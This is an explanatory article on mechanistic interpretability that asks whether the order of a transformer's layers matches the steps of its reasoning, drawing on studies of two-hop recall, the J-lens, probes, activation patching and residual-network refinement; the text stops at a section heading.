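# Does the order in which a neural network computes reflect the structure of its reasoning?

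## What order of computation means in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect. Training then adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, until the outputs are good, and nobody specifies what any particular layer should contribute. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. When it correctly answers a question that takes a person two or three steps, its builders know the order in which the layers ran, but they can't tell from that alone whether the network also worked in steps, or in what order.

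Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, disagree about how the order of a network's computation relates to the order of its reasoning. Some hold that successive layers carry out successive steps of the reasoning. Others think the layers make many small corrections to one guess, and still others find real internal steps that differ from the ones a person would take. Much of the disagreement depends on what it means for a step to happen "at" a layer, which in turn depends on the network's design and the tools researchers use to examine it.

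### The transformer as a grid

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model's layers then update these vectors one after another. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) picture this computation as a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Each cell holds the vector at one position after one layer, called a hidden state. One run from input to output, called a forward pass, produces one new token, which comes from the cell at the last position and the last layer.

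Each layer does two things. Its attention part copies information from one position to another, through several heads that work in parallel. Its MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. The update rule for one position is short:

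$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, and $F_l$ is everything the layer adds. (Strictly, $F_l$ also depends on the streams at earlier positions, through attention.) After the last layer, the stream is therefore the token's original vector plus the sum of what all the layers added.

The plus sign matters for order because each layer adds to the result of the layer below it instead of replacing it. What a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it, and the stream has so many dimensions that different layers can write to separate parts of it without interfering. Elhage and colleagues point out that any two layers are therefore directly connected, however many others lie between them. For example, layer 30 can use what layer 3 wrote without using anything from layers 4 to 29.

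Attention has one restriction, the causal mask, which lets a position draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones. In the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", no layer at the token "animal" can hold information from the word "webs", because that word comes later. Any computation that uses "webs" to identify the spider must therefore happen at that word or after it.

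Under these rules, one cell can affect another only if it sits in an earlier layer and at the same or an earlier position. Many pairs of cells have no order between them. For example, the state at position 2 in layer 20 and the state at position 5 in layer 3 cannot affect each other, even though layer 3 is the earlier layer, so comparing layer numbers across positions can be misleading.

Information can return from the top of the grid to the bottom only through the token that a forward pass produces, which joins the input of the next pass. Chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, uses this path to give the model more steps in sequence. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* that a token carries only about 15 bits, compared with about 41,000 for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers.

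The architecture does not determine which layer adds two numbers or looks up a fact, and it does not make neighbouring layers depend on each other. Suppose layer 11 reads only parts of the residual stream that layer 10 does not change. Layer 11 would then have contributed the same thing had it run first, so the order of the two layers does not reflect a dependence between them. The order within a layer is also partly a convention. The usual design runs attention and then the MLP, but some variants of GPT run both at once, as Meng and colleagues note.

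### The order that a problem requires

A problem has its own order, set by which values depend on others. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 step by step, one adds 3 and 4 to get 7, then doubles it. The 7 is an intermediate variable, a value that appears in neither the question nor the answer. A dependency graph has an arrow from each value to every value computed directly from it. Here, arrows run from 3 and 4 to 7, and from 7 and 2 to 14.

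The question about the animal that spins webs works the same way, but with facts instead of sums. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Answering it takes two lookups, or hops, from webs to spider and from spider to eight. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. A question with $k$ hops starts from a subject $e_0$ and applies one relation after another, $e_{i+1} = r_i(e_i)$, until it reaches the answer $e_k$. The entities in between are called bridge entities. In the example, $e_0$ is "webs", the bridge entity $e_1$ is the spider, and $e_2$ is eight.

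A chain like this fixes a complete order, but most problems are not chains. In (3 + 4) × (9 − 5), the addition and subtraction must both be done before the multiplication, but either can come first. This is called a partial order. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) uses partial orders in its measurements. It represents logic puzzles, word problems and programming tasks as directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) of premises, intermediate conclusions and answers. In a DAG, following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The distance between two items is the length of the longest path of arrows connecting them. Items on separate branches have no such path, so the researchers exclude those pairs when they train and score their distance measure. They chose the longest path over the shortest because a conclusion with several premises can't be reached until all of them are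 available.

A transformer can easily work on separate branches at the same time, in different heads or at different positions. It would therefore be unsurprising to find 7 and 4 in the same layer, or to find the 4 first, but surprising to find 28 before either of them.

One problem can have several graphs, so when a network's internal order conflicts with the graph a researcher drew, the network may be correctly following another one. For example, multiplying out the brackets turns (3 + 4) × 2 into 3 × 2 + 4 × 2, which gives 14 through the intermediate values 6 and 8 instead of 7. If the expression appeared often enough in training, a network could store the 14 directly, and the graph would then have no intermediate variable. For the spider question, a network might recall the leg counts of several animals first, then pick one once it has identified the animal.

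### Decodable, computed and used

Asking which layer of a network "has" the 7 can mean any of three things. The 7 is decodable at a layer if some tool can recover it from the hidden states there. It is computed at the layer where the network first combines the 3 and the 4 into it. It is used where a later part of the network takes it as input and the output changes as a result. People often confuse these because they nearly coincide in an ordinary computer program.

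The point at which a decoder can read a value from a neural network may differ from the point at which the network computes it. If the network's internal state holds 3 and 4 separately, a powerful enough decoder can add them itself and output 7 before the network has done so. The network may also have computed a value but stored it in a form that the decoder cannot read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from how complex a decoder must be to extract it, and cites work in which a non-linear decoder recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than linear ones did. A value can also be present and readable but have no effect on the network's output.

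An experiment with images shows that information can be easy to read from a network's state without being used there to produce the answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as its tokens, to count up to ten black shapes. The model learned to do this without error, giving its answer from an extra token, CLS, that represents the whole image. By the middle layers, a simple classifier could read the count from the CLS token with more than 90% accuracy. But when they replaced the CLS state at that depth with the state from an image with a different count, the model's answer stayed the same. Replacing the CLS state changed the answer only in the last layers.

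The patches that contained shapes showed the opposite pattern. In the middle layers, a classifier could recover little about the total from them. But when the researchers took the state of one shape from a two-shape image and put it in the same place in a one-shape image, the answer changed from 1 to 2, even though that shape was in both images. In the last layers, the classifier read the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing them had no effect. Huang and Chang saw this pattern in 20 pairs of images. With three or four shapes, a replacement often moved the answer towards the other image's count without reaching it, so the middle-layer patches probably carry hints about the number rather than the number itself. This result from one small model proves that the two measures can disagree, but it is little evidence of how often they do so in language models.

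### Tools for reading and altering hidden states

The logit lens is the tool that takes the least compute. At the end of a forward pass, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same operation to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, applies it to Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower of the displayed layers give continuations such as "been" and "a"; "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The lens measures only whether a value can be decoded in the format of the final output. Early layers tend to store things in a different format, and the lens then returns gibberish. The first layer at which a value becomes decodable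 therefore depends partly on the tool. In the same article, a newer related tool, the J-lens, finds "Spiders" in the same model at layer 21. An older alternative, the tuned lens, addresses the format problem by training a translation for each layer so that its readout matches the model's final output. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it tends to skip the unspoken intermediates and show the answer, because it is trained to match that output.

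A probe is a separate classifier, trained on labelled examples to predict some property from a network's internal states (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The simplest sort, a linear probe, uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. Its success shows that the property is linearly decodable at that layer, but sometimes this reveals little of interest, because a probe can score well by memorising individual words. Researchers therefore also train it on random labels as a control (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B told two tasks apart at ceiling accuracy in every layer, since the tasks used different vocabulary. The probe therefore could not show at which layer the distinction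 mattered, whereas interventions had their effect in one region, around layer 5.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap in more detail in Gemma 2 9B. They used a probe for truthfulness and split the model's states at layer 20 into thousands of component features. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features from the overlap flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high for the probe alone and 1% for 16 random ones. The probe's features still had more effect than random ones, but a probe cannot show when the network uses a value, and it gives only weak evidence about when the network computed it.

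*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to decode a hidden state into words. The method copies one hidden state from a run on a source prompt. It then runs the model on a second prompt written to draw out the content of that state, such as "Tell me facts about X", and overwrites the state at X with the copy. The text the model generates is the readout. Through successive layers, the readouts for the last token of "Alexander the Great" went from Great Britain to the Great Depression and only then to Alexander. Patchscopes need no training data and work in early layers where the logit lens fails. However, as the paper acknowledges, the layers that run after the copying can add information, which matters for questions of order. If a state that contains only "spider" is copied into a suitable prompt, the model may well produce "eight", although the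 original run had not yet computed that. The readout therefore shows what a strong decoder can get from a state.

Activation patching tests which of a model's internal states affect its answer. Meng and colleagues first have a model complete a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally. They then run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". Finally, they repeat the noisy run with the original state restored in one cell of the grid and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. This tests whether that state is enough to bring the answer back. On average across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one cell, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.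 Liu and colleagues instead put a damaged state into a clean run to test whether the answer depends on that state.

Of the four tools, only patching tests whether the network uses the information in a state. But patching a cell that matters may have no effect, because later layers can rewrite its contents from other positions. Huang and Chang tentatively explain their inert CLS token this way. Copying a whole state also moves everything in it, so a changed answer does not show which value in it caused the change. Swapping a smaller part of the state helps with this second problem. In the Claude study, the researchers replaced only the component that stood for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Causal abstraction uses such comparisons to formally test whether a network implements a given algorithm.

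Researchers infer when a network computes a value, because none of these methods observes it directly. If replacing the representation of spider with that of ant at some layer changes the answer in the right way, the network must have had a usable representation of the spider by then, which sets a latest possible layer. The earliest possible layer is harder to establish, since failing to find a value may only mean that the tool couldn't detect it.

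### Three views, applied to a two-hop question

On the step-by-step view, successive layers compute successive reasoning steps, so depth in the network corresponds to time when working through a problem on paper. For chained questions, Liu and colleagues call this the hop-aligned hypothesis. Each hop has its own function, $e_{i+1} = F_i(e_i, r_i)$, and its own group of layers, with later hops using later layers. "Spider" should therefore become decodable at an earlier layer than "eight". Replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer if done before the layers that look up the number of legs, but not after them.

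On the refinement view, the layers mostly adjust a single developing prediction. Each layer makes a small correction, and no reasoning step belongs to a particular layer. If this view is right, plausible next words for the spider question should appear well before the final layer, and "eight" should gradually become the most likely of them. Deleting a single middle layer should weaken the answer slightly without removing an identifiable step. The Gemma readout, which goes from "been" to "legs" to "eight", fits both this view and the step-by-step view about equally well, so a logit lens alone will not show which is correct.

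According to the different-route view, the network has real internal steps, but they differ from the ones a person would expect or come in a different order. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews candidates, including a small transformer that finds paths through a tree by working backwards from the goal, and factual shortcuts in which a model links the subject to the answer without representing the bridge entity. In the spider question, leg counts might become active before the network identifies the animal, or "webs" might lead directly to "eight", in which case replacing the network's representation of the spider would not change the answer. Because the view allows such different outcomes, it is harder to refute than its rivals unless its defenders specify the route in advance.

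The token position a researcher reads can determine which view the evidence seems to support. Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answers correctly. At the last token of the subject, the bridge entity first became decodable at layer 4.6 on average, and at the last token of the question, the answer did so at layer 10.1. The step-by-step view predicts this order. But at the last token of the question, the bridge entity became decodable only at layer 11.8, after the answer. A researcher who looked only at that position would conclude that the model found the answer first, even though the bridge entity was already decodable at an earlier position, in layers low enough for the answer to draw on it.

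## The view that layers carry out reasoning steps in order

The step-by-step view grew out of research on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Older programs for analysing text usually worked in stages: one labelled each word's part of speech, the next worked out the grammar of the sentence, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes for these tasks on BERT's layers. The information became available in roughly the same order as in the older programs, with parts of speech in the lowest layers and shared references in the highest, although nobody had built that order into the model.

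Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined this evidence in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and found that it did not support a clean division of the layers. They used a probe that also took token positions into account and found stronger regularities than depth alone could explain. Both studies measured what could be decoded from the layers, so neither could show whether BERT used its early results to compute the later ones.

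More recent work makes a narrower claim, the hop-aligned hypothesis, that each hop of a chained question is handled by its own group of layers, with later hops in higher layers. Any system that answers by two lookups must do them in order if the second depends on the first, so the evidence has to show that the hops use separate groups of layers.

### A small transformer that follows a chain

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, small enough for them to find such a computation in its weights. Each input listed links as pairs of tokens, in no particular order, followed by a starting token. Given "a b, d e, b c, a", for example, the model had to follow two links from a, through b, and output c. No pair in the test set had appeared in training, so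 the model had to read the links from the input rather than rely on memorised ones.

In layer 0, the first of the three layers, the second token of every pair copies the first, so the position of b now also holds a. In layer 1, the last position, which holds the starting token a, attends to the position with the copied a and fetches b from it. In layer 2, the last position attends to the position with the copied b and fetches c, which becomes the output. Layers 1 and 2 therefore each carry out one step of the chain.

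By layer 2, however, the last position holds both a and b, and it must search for b alone. The model keeps them apart by means of the matrix $W_l$ that each attention layer applies to whatever it copies. After layer 1, the last position contains $a + bW_1$, while the position that ends the second link contains $bW_0 + c$. In a space with many dimensions, random matrices barely interfere with one another. If a vector $x$ is a sum of $n$ items, each multiplied by its own random matrix, then multiplying $x$ by the transpose of one of those matrices approximately recovers the matching item:

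$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i W_i, \qquad xW_i^{\mathsf T} = a_i + O\!\left(\sqrt{n/d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, and the last term is the noise from the other items. Wang and colleagues call each matrix a buffer, since it works like a separate storage slot. Layer 2 has to compare what the last position stored in buffer 1 with what other positions stored in buffer 0, and give a high score where the two tokens are the same. If $M_2$ is the matrix with which layer 2 compares positions, this requires

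$$W_1 M_2 W_0^{\mathsf T} \approx I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged.

In the trained model, this product was indeed close to the identity. Accuracy was 100% on new links between familiar tokens and over 82% on chains that included a token absent from the training data. Both figures rose during training along with the model's score for matching tokens. The researchers also set the weights of an eight-layer transformer by hand using the same scheme, and it could follow seven steps without training.

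If the model needs separate buffers, adding more should help it learn. Wang and colleagues added fixed random matrices, whose strength the model could adjust, to the attention weights. The three-layer model could then learn the task from 30,000 examples, which the original could not do. Adding identity matrices, which put different items into the same buffer, did not help. In a 12-layer GPT-2 model, the random matrices cut the training needed for three-step logic puzzles by 75%.

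This is the clearest example of layers taking reasoning steps in order, partly because the task leaves few alternatives. The links are new each time, so the model cannot recall a stored answer, and it has enough layers to take one step in each. Wang and colleagues find that a transformer with fewer layers than the chain has steps can work on several links in parallel. When two attention layers move information in turn, that information carries the product of their matrices, which acts as another buffer, so the number of possible buffers doubles with each layer. Even in this simple setting, the network can learn to take one step per layer, but the architecture does not require it.

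### From Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Large language models store millions of facts in their weights, and the answer to a two-hop question may well have appeared in their training data. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the model first identified Texas or had memorised the completion.

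The researchers first trained a replacement, made of 30 million features, for the model's MLP layers. A feature is a unit that is active only occasionally and often responds to one recognisable concept. The researchers then traced which features increased the activity of which others on this prompt, and grouped features with similar meanings. In the resulting diagram, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. These two branches combine to promote "Austin". The diagram matches the question's dependency graph quite closely, and in both, the branches do not depend on each other.

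A diagram of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it by altering Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely intact. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

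In the more specific test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones at the same point. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still said Dallas and the intervention didn't refer directly to Sacramento. Some later part of the model must take a state as input and produce its capital. Swapping in places that were not US states also worked, but sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

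Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut in the same prompt, alongside the route through Texas. Both routes favour the same answer, so the model can be doing two-step reasoning and direct recall at once. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. So although the Dallas example shows that a large model can work through an intermediate step, it can't be used to estimate how often one does.

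### Reading intermediate results with the Jacobian lens

The study of Claude's J-space, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, appeared in July 2026 and tested many more prompts. Its main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which addresses the logit lens's trouble with early layers. Imagine changing the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$ very slightly. The remaining layers turn this into a change in the final-layer state at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that relates the second change to the first. The researchers averaged it over all pairs of positions in 1,000 ordinary texts:

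$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

To read a state, they multiply it by $J_l$ and then convert the result into scores for words with the model's own output matrix, $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

The top words on the list are those that such a state tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text. Averaging over many texts removes effects that occur only in one context. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity.

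Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the residual stream at each layer. The J-space consists of the states that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's states. Its contents make sense only from about a third of the way through the network, and in the last few layers they switch to representing the next word of the output.

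In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens first gave "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers, and "seven" later still. None of these words appeared in the model's output. The whole sequence came from a single token position, so interpreting it doesn't require comparing layers across positions.

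A longer calculation gave a similar result. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list in that order. But all three numbers became more prominent together through the early part of the J-space's range. They separated only at around 71% of the network's depth, and 42 reached the top about eight percentage points after 21. Activation patching showed that the model relied on the numbers at the same depths, so the order is not just a product of the readout. Still, the joint rise suggests that the network may start computing later results before it has finished the earlier ones.

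The swap of "spider" for "ant", which changed the answer from 8 to 6, came from a set of 50 two-hop questions. Replacing the unstated intermediate with another of the same kind made the corresponding answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Such a swap could change the answer directly if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the depths at which each intervention worked. Swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17% earlier. If it had worked only by carrying part of the answer, the two should have taken effect at the same depth.

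Under the hop-aligned hypothesis, the bridge entity is an input to a function, and another experiment tested this directly. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The same edit produced the right answer for China each time. Across 16 such functions, with countries, months, animals and number words as inputs, swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the edit's strength. They worked most often for countries and least often for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may store them in directions that the lens does not match well.

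In the most drastic test, the researchers removed the J-space by deleting the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, while the model still wrote fluently, classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, as one would expect if the deleted content included intermediate results. However, the model also got much worse at translation, summarisation and trivia, which are not obviously chains of steps. The test shows that multi-step answers depend on something in the J-space, but provides no evidence about the order in which it appears.

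### Nanda's review and replication

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to review the work before publication. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he accepts its main scientific claim, that language models keep some intermediate variables in a kind of working memory during a forward pass. He found the long sum especially convincing because its intermediate results appeared in separate bands of layers, and the same bands appeared with a method that did not use the J-lens. The published readings cover only 25 evenly spaced layers, so the divisions between bands may be less sharp than they look.

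Nanda then worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to build a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using 25 short texts instead of the original 1,000. They reproduced several findings. Words in different languages shared intermediate representations, and swapping them changed the output. The layers again fell into bands, though with more overlap than in Claude. The arithmetic experiment and one on planning rhymes failed. Nanda thinks they plausibly failed because the team made an error or because the model is less capable.

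In two-hop recall, swapping the intermediate changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better, so the comparison that had ruled out a simpler explanation in Claude did not rule it out in Qwen. Nanda illustrates that explanation with a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might connect champagne with a general direction for "Frenchness", separately represent that the question asks for a capital city, and add the two to get Paris. France would then be readable from the model's state, and replacing it would change the answer, even though the model never retrieved France first and then its capital. Nanda doubts that this happens in Claude, and suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with too many pairs like France and Paris.

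These failures weaken the evidence about the order of reasoning more than they weaken the paper as a whole. Nanda's replication supports the existence of a working memory, but the two experiments most relevant to order, the arithmetic and the timing of two-hop swaps, did not replicate. For now, that part of the evidence comes only from Claude models. Nanda also points out that the J-lens finds variables but reveals little about how the model computes them.

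### Why a late first hop can spoil the answer

If layers carry out reasoning steps in order, a model should sometimes run out of layers before it finishes. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact stored only in layer 10 can't be retrieved at layer 20. Some failures on two-hop questions should therefore occur because the first hop finished too late for the second, even though the model stores both facts.

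Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They started with 82,020 questions and removed those that a model could answer with part of the question missing. For instance, a model that answered "Yoko Ono" to "the spouse of Imagine" had probably linked the song to Ono directly. They then used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which they could decode John Lennon at the last token of "Imagine", and the first at which they could decode Yoko Ono at the last token of the question.

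The table's first three numeric columns give average layers. The last column gives the share of failures that a repair at the question's final token could fix.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity, correct answers | Final answer, correct answers | Bridge entity, failures | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 16.2 | 9.1 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 16.9 | 7.4 | 36% |
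| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 30.7 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 13.5 | 6.3 | 62% |

In all six models, the bridge entity became decodable before the answer. The results give less support to the idea that failures come from a late first hop. The bridge entity appeared clearly later in failed cases than in successful ones for Llama 3 8B, but the difference was slight for Llama 2 7B, and in two other models it appeared earlier in failed cases.

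The repair, which Biran and colleagues call back-patching, is a more direct test. They recorded a hidden state at a late layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer. The state then passed through some of the same layers a second time. Depending on the model and the position, this produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had previously got wrong. The inserted state came entirely from the model's own run on that question, so the model had apparently failed on these questions because it could not apply the earlier layers to that state.

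These percentages are best read as an upper limit, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such combinations, so some may work by luck. But random disturbance would be unlikely to produce the pattern of successes they found. At the final token, successes were most common when they inserted a state from the upper layers into the lower ones, and at the end of the first hop, inserting a state near the top of the network never worked.

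Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, examined a harder word order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The causal mask prevents the model from using the word "spouse" when it processes "mother". Llama 2 7B answered 52.3% of 568 questions about people correctly, and in 42.4% of cases it gave the intermediate person, here the mother. In these failures, the last position drew heavily on what the upper layers had computed at the word "mother", but only around layer 28, which left a few layers to look up her husband. Those layers raised the probability of the correct answer, but raised the mother's probability by more. This partly supports Biran and colleagues, except that the second lookup does start but is outweighed.

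Yu and colleagues then built the repair into the model with a component called back attention. After a normal forward pass, it lets a low layer attend to the states of higher layers and adds the result to the low layer's input. The layers then run again. A one-layer transformer trained from scratch on sums of two or three numbers scored 83.8% without back attention and 93.8% with it, slightly more than the 92.5% of an ordinary two-layer model. The researchers also added back attention to layer 6 of five existing language models, and accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 and from 3.9% to 34.6% in Qwen 2.5.

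The gains in the existing models are hard to interpret because the researchers trained back attention on examples and compared the modified models with ones that had received no such training. Some of the improvement may come from practice at the task. Yu and colleagues made a better comparison by adding back attention to different layers of one model, Llama 7B, and training it on sums each time. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 93.2% with back attention at layer 6 and declined steadily when they placed it higher. Since the training was available at every layer, the decline suggests that a result helps the model more when more layers remain to use it.

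### What the case leaves unproved

Almost all the evidence from large models concerns two-hop questions. Liu and colleagues object that researchers have mostly relied on these, often with fixed wording, or on models trained specially on invented facts. On three- and four-hop questions, they report layer-order inversion, in which the final answer can become decodable at an earlier layer than a bridge entity it depends on. They also cite an experiment in which a model could still answer some chained questions after researchers removed its knowledge of the first hop.

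It is also unclear how often models take the intermediate step when they could do without it. In Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in only 46% of questions that the model answered correctly, even after filtering out likely shortcuts. In the Claude study, at least 30% of the swaps failed to produce the expected answer. In those cases, the tools may have missed the intermediate or only partly replaced it, or the model may have reached the answer another way. Even a successful swap shows only that later layers can use a bridge entity if one is there. The unaltered model may still get much of its answer from a direct association, as Claude 3.5 Haiku partly did with Dallas.

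The claim that each hop has its own group of layers is the weakest part of the case. Back-patching works by sending the second hop through layers that normally handle the first, which would be surprising if those layers were specialised for first steps. Yu and colleagues also place the lookups for both relations in the same part of Llama 2 7B, roughly layers 20 to 31. These results fit better with a general lookup ability, spread over many layers, that operates on whatever information has reached them. The second hop would then tend to come later because its input arrives later, and a model that obtained that input sooner, or could answer without it, would not need to follow the same order.

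## The view that layers gradually refine a guess

If a network can perform the same kind of lookup at many different layers, losing one layer should do little harm. Researchers first saw something like this in image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained two networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, then deleted single layers from each. One was VGG, an older design in which each layer replaces the output of the one before. Its accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they removed. The other was a residual network of 54 blocks, each of which adds its output to a running state, as a transformer's layers do. Deleting one block made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. With ten blocks deleted, the error rate was only about 20%. When the researchers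 shuffled blocks, the error rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling.

Veit and colleagues explain this by writing out the update rule. After two blocks, the state is

$$h_2 = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1\big(h_0 + F_0(h_0)\big)$$

Information can pass through or skip each block, so $n$ blocks provide $2^n$ routes from input to output. Deleting one block leaves half of these routes intact, whereas deleting a layer from VGG breaks its only route. The shorter routes also matter most in training. In a 110-layer network, most of the training signal came through routes only 10 to 34 layers long.

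*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) pointed out that these results conflict with the usual account of deep learning, in which each layer builds a new and more abstract set of features from the last. On that account, a layer that received the wrong set should fail. The paper proposed instead that the layers within a stage, a run of successive layers, all estimate the same set of features, roughly at first and then more accurately. In a 50-layer network with four stages, the average error of the early estimates was close to zero in the first three stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. Estimates in the fourth stage were consistently below the final values. On this theory, new features appear only between stages, where the network changes the size of its state. A transformer's state stays the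 same size throughout, so the theory doesn't predict where in a language model one round of refinement ends and another begins.

### Why training favours direct improvements

The main theoretical argument for refinement comes from Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. Let $\text{Loss}(h)$ be the error the network would make if its output layer read the state $h$ immediately, with no further blocks. If a block's contribution $F_l$ is small, its effect on the error is approximately

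$$\text{Loss}(h_l + F_l) \approx \text{Loss}(h_l) + \nabla\text{Loss}(h_l)\cdot F_l$$

The gradient, $\nabla\text{Loss}$, points in the direction in which the error rises fastest. The last term is therefore negative when $F_l$ points at least partly the other way. Training lowers the error on the left, so it pushes the block to move the state directly towards a better answer. Applying the same step to all $L$ blocks gives

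$$\text{Loss}(h_L) \approx \text{Loss}(h_0) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\nabla\text{Loss}(h_l)\cdot F_l(h_l)$$

Each block thus resembles one step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, except that it changes the state instead of the weights.

Jastrzębski and colleagues checked this in four image networks by measuring the angle between each block's output and the gradient. Every block's output pointed towards lower error, most clearly in the upper blocks. The upper blocks also made small changes, and many of the images they corrected had been only narrowly misclassified. In two of the networks, though, the first few blocks changed the state drastically, and removing the very first was catastrophic. The researchers concluded that lower blocks mostly build new representations and higher blocks mostly refine them.

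The equation shows that every block has a direct way to reduce the error, and that training will use it, but some blocks could still carry out reasoning steps that mainly prepare inputs for later blocks. Suppose one block writes the 7 in (3 + 4) × 2 and a later block doubles it. Writing the 7 may not bring the state any closer to "14" as the output layer would read it, so the first block's own term in the sum could be zero. But the later block's term depends on the state it receives, which now includes the 7, and training adjusts the first block for this indirect benefit too.

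### Deleting, swapping and reordering a transformer's layers

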